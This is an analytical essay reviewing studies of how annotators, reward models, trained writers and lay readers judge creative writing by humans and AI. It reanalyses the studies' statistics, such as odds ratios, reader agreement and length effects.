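The claim that the pairs differ only in subjective quality is also doubtful. An automatic screen removed about 15% of the texts for serious errors or for ignoring the request. But under the scoring guide, annotators still had to consider grammar, logic and how well a text met the request, and give a 1 to texts in the wrong language, so some texts may have lost because they had more mistakes.

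The winning texts are also longer. In English, they average 1,450 words, compared with 840 for the losing texts. Their lengths vary more, with a standard deviation of 1,802 words compared with 593. The median winner is longer than the median loser by only about 21%, so a few very long winners could account for much of the gap between the averages. In Chinese, the winners are 28% longer on average.

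*Beyond Correctness* interprets the wider spread as a sign that creative work varies more in length than mediocre work, which follows a formula. That may be true, but annotators could also have rewarded length itself. The averages can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't show how often the longer text in a pair won, a figure Fein and colleagues reported for Reddit. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses 263 of the pairs and repeats the claim that they are length-matched.

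### One model's 81.8%

The paper's main result is that generative reward models are more accurate than sequence classifiers. Sequence classifiers read a text and output a score, as the best LitBench model does, while generative reward models write out an analysis before giving a verdict. According to the abstract, sequence classifiers average 52.7%, close to guessing, and generative reward models "achieve 81.8% accuracy".

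The figure of 52.7% is an average of eight results, from four classifiers in two languages. But 81.8% is the single best result, from a model called RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B on the English pairs. The three generative models produced these results:

| Generative reward model | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 50.3% | 56.8% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.6% | 62.5% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 73.3% | 81.8% |

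Their average is 64.6%, so the advantage over classifiers is about 12 points, not 29. Without the best model, the average falls to 58%. One classifier, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 62.6% in English, which equals the larger DeepSeek model and beats the smaller one. On 1,200 pairs, 62.6% is far above what guessing would produce, so the claim that classifiers can't be told apart from chance doesn't hold for all of them.

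The table of classifier results probably contains an error as well. The English rows for AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have the same average, the same standard deviation and the same scores in seven of eight genres, differing only for functional documents (48.0% against 49.0%). Two models of such different size and training are unlikely to match this closely, so one row is probably a copy of the other. Removing either row raises the classifiers' average only to 53.5%, but the true figure for one of the models is unknown. The paper's claim that larger classifiers do no better relies partly on the suspect row.

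The classifiers had also not been trained on creative writing data of this kind. AceMath is a reward model for mathematics, so it unsurprisingly can't judge poetry. LitBench's best model has the same basic design and reached 78% after training on stories. The poor results may therefore be due to unsuitable training rather than the design.

*Beyond Correctness* also reports that accuracy varies widely between genres. On Chinese poetry, different classifiers scored from 18.2% to 81.8%. These scores match 2 and 9 correct out of 11, so the category probably has about 11 pairs. With 11 pairs, a model guessing at random would get at most 2 or at least 9 right about one time in 15.

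On roughly 23 pairs of English scripts, 13 of the 14 LLM judges scored below 50%, and three scored 17.4%. So many would not fall below 50% if they were guessing independently. The judges seem to share a standard for scripts that differs from the annotators', but there are too few pairs to identify it.

### Four thousand pairs from screenwriters

A third dataset, from the Alibaba paper *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), uses professional screenwriters as judges. They compared two continuations of the same story, working from character profiles, the plot so far and an outline of the next part. They labelled more than 4,000 pairs for training and another 500 for testing, and gave written reasons for their choices on the test pairs.

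The best reward model in the study, which writes an analysis before its verdict, matched the screenwriters on 68.3% of the test pairs. Claude 4 Sonnet matched them on 62.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 60.0%, and a Bradley–Terry model on 54.1%. With 500 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so the best model's lead over Claude is less certain than its lead over the Bradley–Terry model.

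The training labels come only partly from screenwriters. The researchers needed examples of written reasoning, so they had Gemini judge every pair in both orders and kept its explanation only if both verdicts matched the screenwriter's choice. About 1,400 pairs passed, roughly a third of the total, so the first stage of training used only pairs on which Gemini agreed with the screenwriters. A later stage used the remaining pairs, along with pairs that several AI models had labelled unanimously. An appendix describes the preference data as machine annotations, which is hard to reconcile with the main text. Only the test set clearly rests on professional judgment.

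Li, Lei and colleagues don't report how often two screenwriters agree, so we can't tell how much room the model has to improve on 68.3%. As a rough comparison, two of Baer's judges would agree about 68% of the time on which of two randomly chosen children's stories is better. If screenwriters agree at a similar rate, the model already predicts one screenwriter's choice about as well as another screenwriter would.

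### Whether written reasons help

LitBench's creators found that written reasoning made their models worse. *Beyond Correctness* concludes that reasoning may be necessary, and the screenwriter study also favours it:

| | LitBench | WritingPreferenceBench (English) | Screenwriters' test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | Reddit votes | Trained annotators | Screenwriters |
| Models that only output a score | 78% (best) | 46.8–62.6% | 51.8–54.1% |
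| Models that write reasons first | 72% | 56.8–81.8% | 64.5–68.3% |
| Trained for this dataset? | Yes | No | Yes |

LitBench has the cleanest comparison. Fein and colleagues trained generative models on the same pairs with and without written reasons, and the versions that answered only "A" or "B" did almost as well as the best Bradley–Terry model. In the other two studies, the models that write reasons also differ from the score-only models in how they learned, and on WritingPreferenceBench they differ in their training data too, so any of these differences could produce the gap.

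One possible explanation is the source of the reasoning. The LitBench models learned to imitate explanations written by GPT-4.1, which agreed with the voters on only 70.2% of the test pairs, so they may have picked up its preferences as well. The screenwriter study is consistent with this. Models trained only to imitate Gemini's explanations scored between 58.2% and 63.1%. Further training that rewarded correct verdicts, regardless of the reasoning, added about five or six points.

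How the labels were made may also matter. WritingPreferenceBench's annotators followed a written guide, so a model that works through similar criteria is doing roughly what they did, whereas Reddit voters had no guide. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 42 sets of real-world preferences, including votes on r/WritingPrompts, in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. They compared models restricted to criteria that people can put into words with models that learned directly from the texts. Stated criteria captured less of the shared preference in community votes than in selections by editors and juries. Giving those criteria more weight also made a model lose more of the preference they didn't cover. Written reasons could have a similar effect on LitBench by drawing attention to the qualities that are easiest to describe.

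This doesn't explain why reasoning didn't help LLM judges on WritingPreferenceBench, where the labels came from a written guide. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro scored 68.7% without extended reasoning. Across the 14 judges, *Beyond Correctness* found almost no relation between reasoning ability and accuracy.

Another possible explanation is the quality of the reasons. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnGRICH* that a model choosing between two texts can easily reach the right verdict for bad reasons, which ordinary training then reinforces. They gave their models extra reward for covering points that human critics would raise. Accuracy improved on all seven of their benchmarks, including LitBench, so the right kind of reasoning can help even when the labels are votes. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train one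 base model with and without written reasons, on both votes and annotators' scores, and vary how it learns to reason.

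## Trained writers and general readers judging the same prose

Reddit voters and professional screenwriters judged different stories, so their labels can't show whether trained writers and general readers would disagree about the same page. In a preregistered study of literary imitation, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) gave trained writers and general readers the same pairs of human and AI prose and collected 10,920 choices. When the AI models worked from instructions alone, trained writers mostly preferred the human text and general readers leaned slightly towards the AI text. After the researchers trained a model further on the books of each author being imitated, both groups chose the AI text more often than not.

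### One assignment for writers and models

The researchers recruited 28 writers from American creative-writing programmes. Nearly all had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual professional degree in the field. The writers imitated 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. For each author, they received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style, and a summary of another passage, from which they wrote their own version in up to 450 words. They chose their authors, had no time limit and earned $75 per excerpt. Three writers imitated each author, which produced 150 human excerpts.

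GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, and each wrote one excerpt per author. The researchers paired every human excerpt with one of the model excerpts. All three models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models write, but they still show how readers differ.

For the second comparison, the researchers bought the books of 30 living authors, cut them into short passages and had GPT-4o summarise each one. They then fine-tuned, or further trained, a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to produce the passages from their summaries, leaving out the passage that the human writers had to imitate. Each copy wrote one excerpt, which the researchers paired with each of the three human excerpts for that author, making 90 pairs.

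The 28 writers also served as the trained readers, though they never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college-educated people in the United States and Britain, recruited through the online platform Prolific. Three trained readers and about 20 general readers judged each pair without knowing where the texts came from. In one task they chose the better-written excerpt. In the other they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt closer to its style. Readers could not choose a tie and had to explain each choice in a few sentences.

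Readers did not compare the imitations with the famous authors' original passages. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), who report on the same experiment in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, explain that readers might have recognised the originals or found them online. Press accounts sometimes misreport this. Literary Hub's page for the podcast episode *Vauhini Vara and Karan Mahajan on When AI Tries to Sound Like Us* says students preferred the AI imitations "to the writers themselves", but the students had preferred them to imitations by other students.

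### What an odds ratio of 0.13 means

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their main results as odds ratios, where values below 1 favour human text. For writing quality, trained readers' odds ratio for the prompted models was 0.13, and the paper reports "six- to eight-fold preferences" for human excerpts. Trained readers still chose the AI text more than one time in four, which is more often than the one in eight or nine that many readers would infer from these figures.

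The difference comes from how the analysis counts choices. If *p* is the share of choices that go to the AI text, the ordinary odds of choosing it are *p*/(1 − *p*). But the analysis enters every choice twice, once as a win or loss for the AI excerpt and once as a win or loss for the human excerpt, and then divides the first set of odds by the second:

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

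The published ratio is therefore the square of the ordinary odds. The square root of 0.13 is 0.36, and odds of 0.36 correspond to choosing AI about 27% of the time. The probabilities in the paper's supplement, 19% for GPT-4o, 43% for Claude and 19% for Gemini, also average 27%. The same relationship holds for the largest quality ratio, 5.42. General readers chose fine-tuned text with a probability of 0.70, so the ordinary odds are 0.70/0.30, or 2.33, which squares to 5.4.

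This table converts all eight ratios. The last column is also a calculation, which works backwards from kappa and each group's overall split between AI and human text:

| Question and AI text | Readers | Published odds ratio | AI chosen | Kappa | Two readers agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted | Trained | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 | 77% |
| Quality, prompted | General | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 | 55% |
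| Quality, fine-tuned | Trained | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 | 84% |
| Quality, fine-tuned | General | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 | 63% |
| Style, prompted | Trained | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 | 83% |
| Style, prompted | General | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 | 55% |
| Style, fine-tuned | Trained | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 | 82% |
| Style, fine-tuned | General | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 | 77% |

The results point the same way as before but are less dramatic. Trained readers preferred human writing to prompted AI writing by a little under three to one, and that ratio depended heavily on the model. They chose Claude's prose 43% of the time, with a margin of error from 33% to 54%, so they may have had no real preference between it and their peers' prose.

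Only GPT-4o was fine-tuned, so the fairest comparison is between its results before and after. Trained readers chose its writing for quality 19% of the time before fine-tuning and 58% after, while general readers chose it 62% of the time before and 70% after. The two stages covered different numbers of authors, but that is unlikely to explain the 39-point rise among trained readers.

It is less certain that trained readers came to prefer the fine-tuned text on quality. They chose it 58% of the time, and the paper gives a range of 52% to 64%. That range accounts for each reader making several choices, but not for three readers judging each pair and usually agreeing, which makes their votes partly redundant. A rough correction widens the range to between 49% and 67%, which includes an even split. Chakrabarty and Dhillon count each pair once, by majority vote, and find that AI won 56 of the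 90 pairs (62%). Chance would produce a result that lopsided only about 3% of the time if the pairs were independent, but they aren't, because the same 30 AI excerpts recur across them. It's safer to conclude that trained readers stopped preferring the human text. Their preference for the AI text on style, at 74%, is much clearer.

The breakdown by author doesn't settle the matter either. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that AI came out ahead on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, but general readers cast 63 of the 72 votes on each author.

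### A preference without a consensus

General readers chose the prompted AI text 57% of the time on quality, but agreement between them was low (kappa = 0.08). A group can have an average preference even when its members rarely agree beyond chance. Suppose every reader independently has a 57% chance of picking the AI text in any pair. Two readers will then both pick the AI text 32% of the time and both pick the human text 18% of the time, so they will agree on about 51% of pairs. A preference this small is easy to detect with 2,850 choices, but it barely helps predict which text a particular reader will choose.

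The same 51% would result if readers belonged to two fixed camps, with 57% always choosing the AI text and 43% always choosing the human text. Unlike kappa, the paper's margins of error can distinguish these cases. Each general reader made about nine quality choices. If they had belonged to fixed camps, adjusting for repeated choices by the same person would have at least doubled the margin of error. The adjustment widened it by only about 15%, so most general readers seem to have chosen AI text in some pairs and human text in others. They may still have had stable tastes for particular kinds of prose, but nobody judged the same pair twice, so the study can't distinguish such tastes from noise.

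Actual agreement was 55%, slightly above 51%, so general readers shared some sense of which texts were better. Averaging their votes makes this shared sense easier to detect, as it did with the students who rated short poems. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the combined vote of 19 general readers a reliability of about 0.62, not far below the 0.68 for three trained readers.

Trained readers show the opposite pattern once the AI is fine-tuned. On average they were close to evenly divided between AI and human text, but two of them agreed on 84% of pairs, compared with about half if they had been guessing, and all three agreed on about three quarters. The AI excerpt clearly won some pairs and clearly lost others. These readers had little trouble telling the two texts apart on quality, though Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that fine-tuning makes AI writing "indistinguishable even to trained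 writers", which may be true of its origin.

They also found no significant difference between the two groups after fine-tuning, when the gap on quality shrank from 38.7 to 6.7 percentage points. But they had only five general readers' judgments per pair. Chakrabarty and colleagues had about four times as many and still found a clear gap on quality, at 58% against 70%.

In preference data, a single vote from a general reader carries very little information about a particular pair. A reward model trained on thousands of pairs could still learn these readers' shared preferences, which here include a mild liking for the prose that chatbots wrote in 2024. A trained reader's vote carries much more information about the pair, but it reflects the standards of a small group.

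Skill may not be the only reason trained readers agreed more often. They earned $75 for ten quality comparisons, while general readers earned about $15 an hour, so the trained readers had more reason to read closely. The researchers removed general readers who rushed or who used AI to write their explanations, so carelessness can't account for the whole difference. Trained readers had also been through similar schooling. One told Chakrabarty and Dhillon that MFA students "come in reading all the same books", and another compared the programmes' effect on writing to AI's tendency to make everything sound alike. The objection to expert panels in creativity research, that people may agree because they have learned the same taste, applies here too.

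### Reasons for choosing

The written explanations show what each group was looking for, or at least what it thought worth mentioning. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that general readers often praised writing for flowing well or being organised and easy to follow. They called passages moving or beautiful without explaining why. Trained readers wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words compared with 79 for general readers, and quoted the text more often. They discussed the narrator's point of view, the precision of an image or how a sentence's rhythm served its meaning.

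Sometimes a trained reader and a general reader noticed the same quality and drew opposite conclusions. In one pair, both texts imitated Tony Tulathimutte, an American writer whose characters spend much of their lives online. The fine-tuned model's version was full of slang and private jokes. A trained reader preferred it because its "idiosyncratic narrative voice" let the character's voice come through. A general reader found it hard to grasp, had to reread it, and preferred the human version for its simple language. Another general reader complained that an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for long sentences, had unbearably long ones.

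Both readers saw that the Tulathimutte imitation was demanding, but they disagreed about whether that was good. A forced choice records their opposite votes but not the observation they shared. In other cases, trained readers agreed in detail. Two rejected an imitation of the French author Annie Ernaux because it over-explained, and both praised a line in the rival text about not knowing what yogurt was.

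The wording of the question may have widened the gap between the two groups. The instructions for the quality task asked readers to consider coherence (how well ideas flow together), fluency and effectiveness, so general readers who praised a text for flowing well were following them. Trained readers got the same instructions but also applied criteria from their education, such as voice and restraint. A different question, such as which passage they would rather keep reading, might have produced different reasons and perhaps different choices.

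A news release from the University of Michigan, *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), says that under simple instructions "writing experts could tell that people wrote better stories". The study it describes shows only that trained and general readers chose differently, but "could tell" implies that the trained readers were right and the general readers were wrong. A publisher who wants to know what will sell may find the general readers' preferences more useful, while an editor of a literary magazine may get more use from the trained readers' preferences.

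### Did trained readers penalise the habits of AI?

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that the reversal happened because fine-tuning removed recognisable traits of AI writing, especially clichés. Trained readers' comments give this some support. Two of the three trained readers who judged GPT-4o's prompted imitation of Tulathimutte objected to the same simile, in which the coming weeks stretch out like overcooked spaghetti. One of them also complained that the ending explained what the passage had already shown.

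The statistical evidence is weaker. The researchers ran every excerpt through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It flagged 97% of the prompted AI excerpts, 3% of the fine-tuned AI excerpts and none of the human ones. In the prompted condition, trained readers were much less likely to choose an excerpt with a high Pangram score. The paper presents this as a penalty for detectable AI text.

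But Pangram gave nearly all human texts a score close to 0 and nearly all prompted AI texts a score close to 1, so the score showed little beyond whether a human or an AI had written the text. In the paper's estimates, moving from a human to an AI excerpt lowers the log-odds of winning on quality by 2.02, and moving from 0 to 1 on the detector lowers them by 2.01. The second result adds little to the first, and it would look much the same if trained readers had disliked the AI texts for reasons unrelated to what made them detectable.

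After fine-tuning, the detector flags only 3% of excerpts (one out of 30), which leaves hardly any detectable texts from which to estimate a penalty. The paper's estimate of how often trained readers would choose a high-scoring fine-tuned excerpt on quality ranges from 37% to 89%, which is consistent with either a penalty or a strong preference.

The researchers also used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things passes through a third. The share of an excerpt's words that belonged to clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between detector scores and trained readers' choices. Three measured features together accounted for 25.4%. After fine-tuning, clichés accounted for 1.3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

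Even if clichés caused all of the 16.4%, about five sixths of the link would remain unexplained. The analysis also can't establish cause, because texts with more clichés probably differed in other ways, such as weaker images or flatter characters. It therefore supports the claim that clichés were one likely reason trained readers disliked prompted AI text, but not the abstract's statement that the reversal "occurs because" fine-tuning eliminates such quirks.

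Fine-tuning may also have added things that trained readers liked. All three who compared a human imitation of Tulathimutte with the fine-tuned model's version chose the model's, praising its humour, contemporary references and strong narrative voice. A text can be free of clichés without having any of these. The correlation between trained readers' quality and style judgments is similarly ambiguous. It fell from 0.64 with prompted models to 0.39 after fine-tuning, and the researchers think this is because signs of AI had been lowering both judgments. But the correlation could also have been higher with prompted models because they were simply poor at both tasks.

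The researchers also regenerated any fine-tuned excerpt that copied the author's words or left out part of the required content. They then had GPT-4o correct grammar, awkward phrasing and logical inconsistencies. The human excerpts apparently weren't copy-edited, since one that the paper reprints contains the misspelling "fanatasizing". Some of the fine-tuned excerpts' gain in quality may therefore come from the editing.

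Researchers could test this explanation by removing the clichés from half of the prompted AI texts, adding clichés to half of the human texts, and asking readers which text they prefer and which they think AI wrote. If trained readers dislike clichés whoever wrote them, the editing should change their choices even when they guess the author wrongly. If they mark texts down for seeming artificial, they should prefer whichever text they think a human wrote.

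### Learning where the text came from

A few weeks after the judging, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the 28 writers. Each writer received 15 pairs of excerpts before the interview. In ten of the pairs, another judge had preferred an AI excerpt to the writer's own. In the other five, the writer had chosen an AI excerpt over a colleague's.

Many of the writers were shaken. One was "pretty horrified" and had expected to be better at recognising AI writing. Another began to wonder which part of their own style no machine could imitate. Some questioned the standards they had used, including one who admitted to "looking primarily for just readability" and worried about having chosen the easier text over the more original one. Others saw the value of writing in the process of thinking it through or the experience behind it, rather than in the text itself.

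The researchers selected these pairs because AI had won them, so the interviews show how writers respond to a series of losses, and a mixed set might have troubled them less. The writers also didn't judge the pairs again, so nobody knows how many choices they would have changed. The interviews do show that the blind test left out something these writers care about. One said that "you want to always be picking the person". A blind comparison deliberately hides who wrote each passage to get a judgment of the words alone, although a reader in a bookshop usually knows who wrote the book.

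### Imitation as a test of writing

The task favoured the fine-tuned models in several ways. Their training rewarded imitation, and they learned from an author's complete works, on average 583 times as much text as the instructions contained. The human writers had 20 sample passages and whatever they already knew of the author. Most of them had been learning to develop their own voice, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that people with MFAs may not be especially good at mimicry.

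The instructions also supplied the events of each passage, so neither people nor models had to invent a plot, and 450 words is too short to develop one. Mauk, a commentator, asks in *a simple question about ai and art* why nearly all attempts to prove that AI can make narrative art rely on short excerpts and on models trained to imitate particular people. Chakrabarty and colleagues answer that an excerpt isolates the voice and quality that a longer work has to sustain. But sustaining them is part of the difficulty. A voice that delights readers for a page can become tiresome over a chapter, and readers can't tell from one page whether an odd detail will matter later.

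Short texts may affect the judging as well as the writing. One of the interviewed writers thought that a reader's initial reaction often dominates with "short pieces deprived of context", which favors smoother texts. That would help explain why general readers leaned towards the prompted models, whose prose was at least easy to follow.

A smaller concern is that the same 28 people both wrote and judged the texts. They might have recognised a classmate's writing or favoured prose like their own, which would have inflated the preference for human text in the first comparison. That can't explain why they then chose the fine-tuned text so often on style. Still, the human texts and the expert judgments all came from one small, similarly educated group, and writers trained elsewhere could have produced different texts and preferred different ones. Earlier studies with other writers, texts and questions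 have reached opposite conclusions about AI fiction.

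## Why studies of AI fiction reach opposite verdicts

In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Porter and Machery compared ChatGPT's poems with those of famous poets. They asked 696 people to rate poems for qualities such as beauty and rhythm. According to a Nature Asia press release, some raters were told, truthfully or not, who or what had written the poems, and they gave a poem lower ratings if they believed it came from AI. Raters who knew nothing about who or what wrote the poems preferred the AI ones. Davis (2024), a computer scientist, replied with *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*.

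Literary experts, by contrast, preferred human writing in two studies described by Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) in *The Reader is the Metric*. In *Pron vs Prompt* (2024), six critics, editors and teachers rated film synopses by GPT-4 and the novelist Patricio Pron without knowing which was which, and preferred GPT-4's in only 13.1% of comparisons. In *Art or Artifice?* (2024), ten experts judged stories from *The New Yorker* and stories that chatbots had written from summaries of the same plots. They applied 14 yes-or-no tests to each story, adapted from the Torrance test of creative thinking. The human stories passed 84.7% of these tests, while those by GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 passed 30% or less.

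Expert and non-expert raters reached opposite verdicts in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024). For the study, 60 people and 60 models wrote five-sentence stories around three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". On a five-point scale for creativity, experts gave the human stories an average of 3.58 and the AI stories 2.33, while non-experts gave the human stories 2.45 and the AI stories 3.65.

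### A separate model for each reader

Marco and colleagues suspected that these results conflict because readers value different things. They combined five existing datasets, with 1,471 texts and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each text. The sentence features include average length, variation in length (which the paper calls rhythm) and how deeply clauses are nested. Other features cover vocabulary, ease of reading, links between neighbouring sentences, the spread of themes, the variety of rhetorical devices, and how predictable the words are to a language model. Several measure the text's mood and how much it shifts.

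They then fitted a separate model to each reader. They added up the reader's ratings for each text, paired texts with different totals, and calculated how the two texts in each pair differed on every feature. They trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees that predicts by majority vote) to use these differences to predict which text the reader had rated higher. The forest also gives each feature an importance score, based on how much that feature helped to sort the pairs. These scores formed a 17-score profile for each reader, and a clustering algorithm divided the profiles into two groups without using any information about who the readers were.

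Most lay readers fell into one group and most experts into the other, while creative-writing students were spread across both. In the mostly lay group, important features included sentence length, nested clauses, varied vocabulary and readability. In the mostly expert group, they included the spread of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and mood. Marco and colleagues conclude that these different priorities are a key reason earlier studies disagree.

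### Different readers, different texts

Their figure showing how often readers preferred AI leaves out one of the five datasets, HANNA. Chhun, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*, built it by paying crowd workers to rate stories from 1 to 5. The table gives HANNA's average ratings instead:

| Readers | Texts | Human writers | AI models | AI preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
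| 68 business students | Film synopses of about 80 words | Contributors to film databases | A small model, BART | 57.6% |
| Crowd workers (HANNA) | Stories from Reddit prompts | Reddit users | Ten systems, GPT-2 the best | Humans 3.76, best AI 2.73 |
| 10 creative-writing students | Comic stories about a fight | Writing students | 12 chatbots | 23.0% |
| 6 literary experts | Film synopses of about 600 words | Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13.1% |
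| Writing professors, agents and writers | Short stories | *New Yorker* authors | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1.3 | 2.2% |

The most expert readers also judged work by the best human writers. No expert panel read the synopses from film databases, and no lay readers read Pron or the *New Yorker* stories. The fall from 57.6% to 2.2% could therefore be due entirely to better human writing, even if business students and critics had the same tastes.

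HANNA's crowd workers rated the human stories a full point above the best model's, which is evidence against any simple claim that lay readers prefer AI. But the ratings weren't blind, because workers saw the human story, labelled as such, beside the story they were rating. When they rated the human story itself, they saw the same text twice, which may have raised its score.

The verdict also depends on which models are tested. *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel, 2024) added stories by newer models to HANNA. One LLM judge gave GPT-2's stories an average of 2.63, the human stories 3.42 and the best new model's stories 4.08. No people rated the new stories, so these scores are only weak evidence that newer models would have reversed HANNA's verdict.

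The 23.0% AI preference rate for creative-writing students hides a similar difference. GPT-4 outscored the human writers on most of the ten criteria, but the rate pools its stories with those of 11 other models. If a student compares a human story with one by each of the 12 models and prefers two of the models' stories, the rate is 17%. A researcher who compared only the best model with the human writers could report the same ratings as a win for that model.

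The panels also answered different questions. The business students' 57.6% comes from adding up ratings for creativity, readability, relevance, understandability and attractiveness. On creativity alone, they slightly favoured the human synopses. Some students also saw true or false labels attributing each synopsis to a person or an AI, although Marco and colleagues describe all the evaluations as blind.

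### What the two profiles measure

The algorithm found the clusters without being told who was an expert, but they could still reflect which texts people read rather than their taste. A feature can help a random forest predict a reader's choices only if it varies among the texts that person read. Marco and colleagues score how much a text's mood varies. In the Pron dataset, the human synopses average 0.91 on this measure and GPT-4's average 0.36, so it separates the two authors well. In HANNA, human and GPT-2 stories both average 0.84. A critic who read the Pron synopses and a crowd worker who read the HANNA stories could therefore get different profiles even if they had the same taste, because the measure would help predict the critic's choices much more than the worker's.

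For each of Pron's judges, about half of the possible pairs contained one human text and one AI text. Since these judges nearly always preferred the human text, a forest model could predict many of their choices just by detecting which text GPT-4 wrote. The features the model relied on might be signs of AI authorship that the judges didn't care about. The two clusters also match the generations of the AI models that wrote the texts. The mostly lay datasets used small models from before ChatGPT, the expert datasets used later chatbots, and the students who fell into both clusters read a mixture of strong and weak chatbots.

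Some profiles are based on very little data. Each creative-writing student read 13 stories, so the researchers had at most 78 pairs per student to estimate the importance of 17 features. They tested the forests on unseen pairs, but those pairs can still contain stories that appeared in the training pairs. A forest can therefore predict that a story will win because it usually won in training, without having learned anything general about the reader's taste.

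An importance score also doesn't show whether readers like or dislike a feature. Marco and colleagues infer that from the average features of the texts each group tended to favour. For example, they conclude that lay readers like varied vocabulary because the AI synopses, which lay readers tended to favour, score higher on it. But the reported averages are negative (−646 for human synopses and −239 for AI ones), which is impossible for a measure that divides a text's length by a count. The conclusion about vocabulary therefore probably rests on a calculation error.

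Marco and colleagues measure originality by adding up the log-probability of every word, so the score depends heavily on a text's length. Both groups gave this score similar weight, which the researchers take as a sign that all readers may value originality. Averaging over words instead of adding them up might not help much. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, found that perplexity, which does average over words, was nearly the same for human and AI plots (7.03 and 7.36).

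### The same stories for both groups

The five-sentence stories are a better test of whether readers differ, because experts and non-experts used the same scale on stories from the same pool. The groups still disagreed by more than a point in each direction. Trained and general readers also disagreed about the same literary imitations, so differences between readers seem to explain at least part of the conflict.

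It is less clear that expertise is the reason. The experts were two psychology graduate students with some experience of creative writing, and they read all 431 stories. The 96 non-experts, recruited online, rated about 14 stories each, which gave five ratings for each of 273 stories. This difference matters because the AI stories resembled one another. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in them, while no five-word phrase in the human stories appeared more than twice. Someone who has read 431 stories may be tired of a magical transformation plot that would seem original after only 14.

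The ratings fit this explanation. The best predictor of the experts' scores was how much a story differed from the others written around the same words. Non-experts tended to score such stories lower and stories with a larger vocabulary higher. Only the two experts could compare each story with the whole set, as Amabile's rules require. The experts also identified the author correctly 94% of the time, against 81% for non-experts, so they may have marked stories down for seeming artificial.

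A decisive study would have expert and lay readers judge texts from the same pool, which would include stories by several models and human writing at several levels, from amateur to professional. Each reader would judge the same number of randomly chosen texts, with the same question, scale and pay, and without knowing who wrote them. If readers' backgrounds explain the conflict, experts and lay readers should disagree whatever the level of the human writing. If the level of the human writing explains it, both groups should favour AI more when the alternative is amateur work. Both explanations may be partly right, and this design could estimate how much each contributes.

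Testing the two profiles would take another experiment. Marco and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish causes, and suggest changing one feature of a text while keeping the others fixed. For example, researchers could vary a story's sentence rhythm and see whether experts' ratings change more than lay readers'.

### Careless reading

Lay raters may seem to have different taste from experts only because many of them barely read the texts. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to collect ratings of stories by Reddit users and GPT-2, none longer than 150 words. On average, about 42% of the ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story. English teachers doing the same task averaged 70 seconds on the human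 stories and 87 on GPT-2's.

The platform's timer overstated how long workers spent on each story, because they often opened several tasks at once. It recorded an average of six minutes per story for one worker, but the median time between that worker's submissions was 13 seconds. Screening doesn't reliably exclude careless workers. For *STORIUM* (2020), Akoury and colleagues accepted only workers with more than 1,000 completed tasks and a 99% approval rate, and most of them still didn't read the context they were given.

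But carelessness wasn't the only reason crowd workers missed the difference between human and GPT-2 stories. Karpinska and colleagues asked some workers to rate only one kind of story and others to rate both kinds side by side:

| | Coherence: human | Coherence: GPT-2 | Enjoyment: human | Enjoyment: GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, one kind only | 3.92–4.11 | 3.82 | 3.37–3.73 | 3.42 |
| Crowd, side by side | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.48 | 2.99 |
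| Teachers, one kind at a time | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.69 | 2.96 |

The ranges come from three groups of workers who rated the same human stories on different days. Workers who saw only human stories and workers who saw only GPT-2's stories gave similar scores, but a clear gap appeared when similar workers saw both kinds together. Those who saw only GPT-2's stories had probably adjusted their standards to them. The teachers rated both kinds, a week apart, and said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, whereas most crowd workers rated only one or two.

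Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?*, also found that English teachers preferred human stories to GPT-2's, though less clearly on grammar. But careful readers can disagree about individual stories. Among Karpinska's teachers, Krippendorff's alpha for enjoyment was about zero for both kinds of story, so low agreement alone isn't evidence of carelessness. *The Next Chapter* (2023) attributes some of the disagreement among crowd workers to different standards, with some much stricter about grammar than others.

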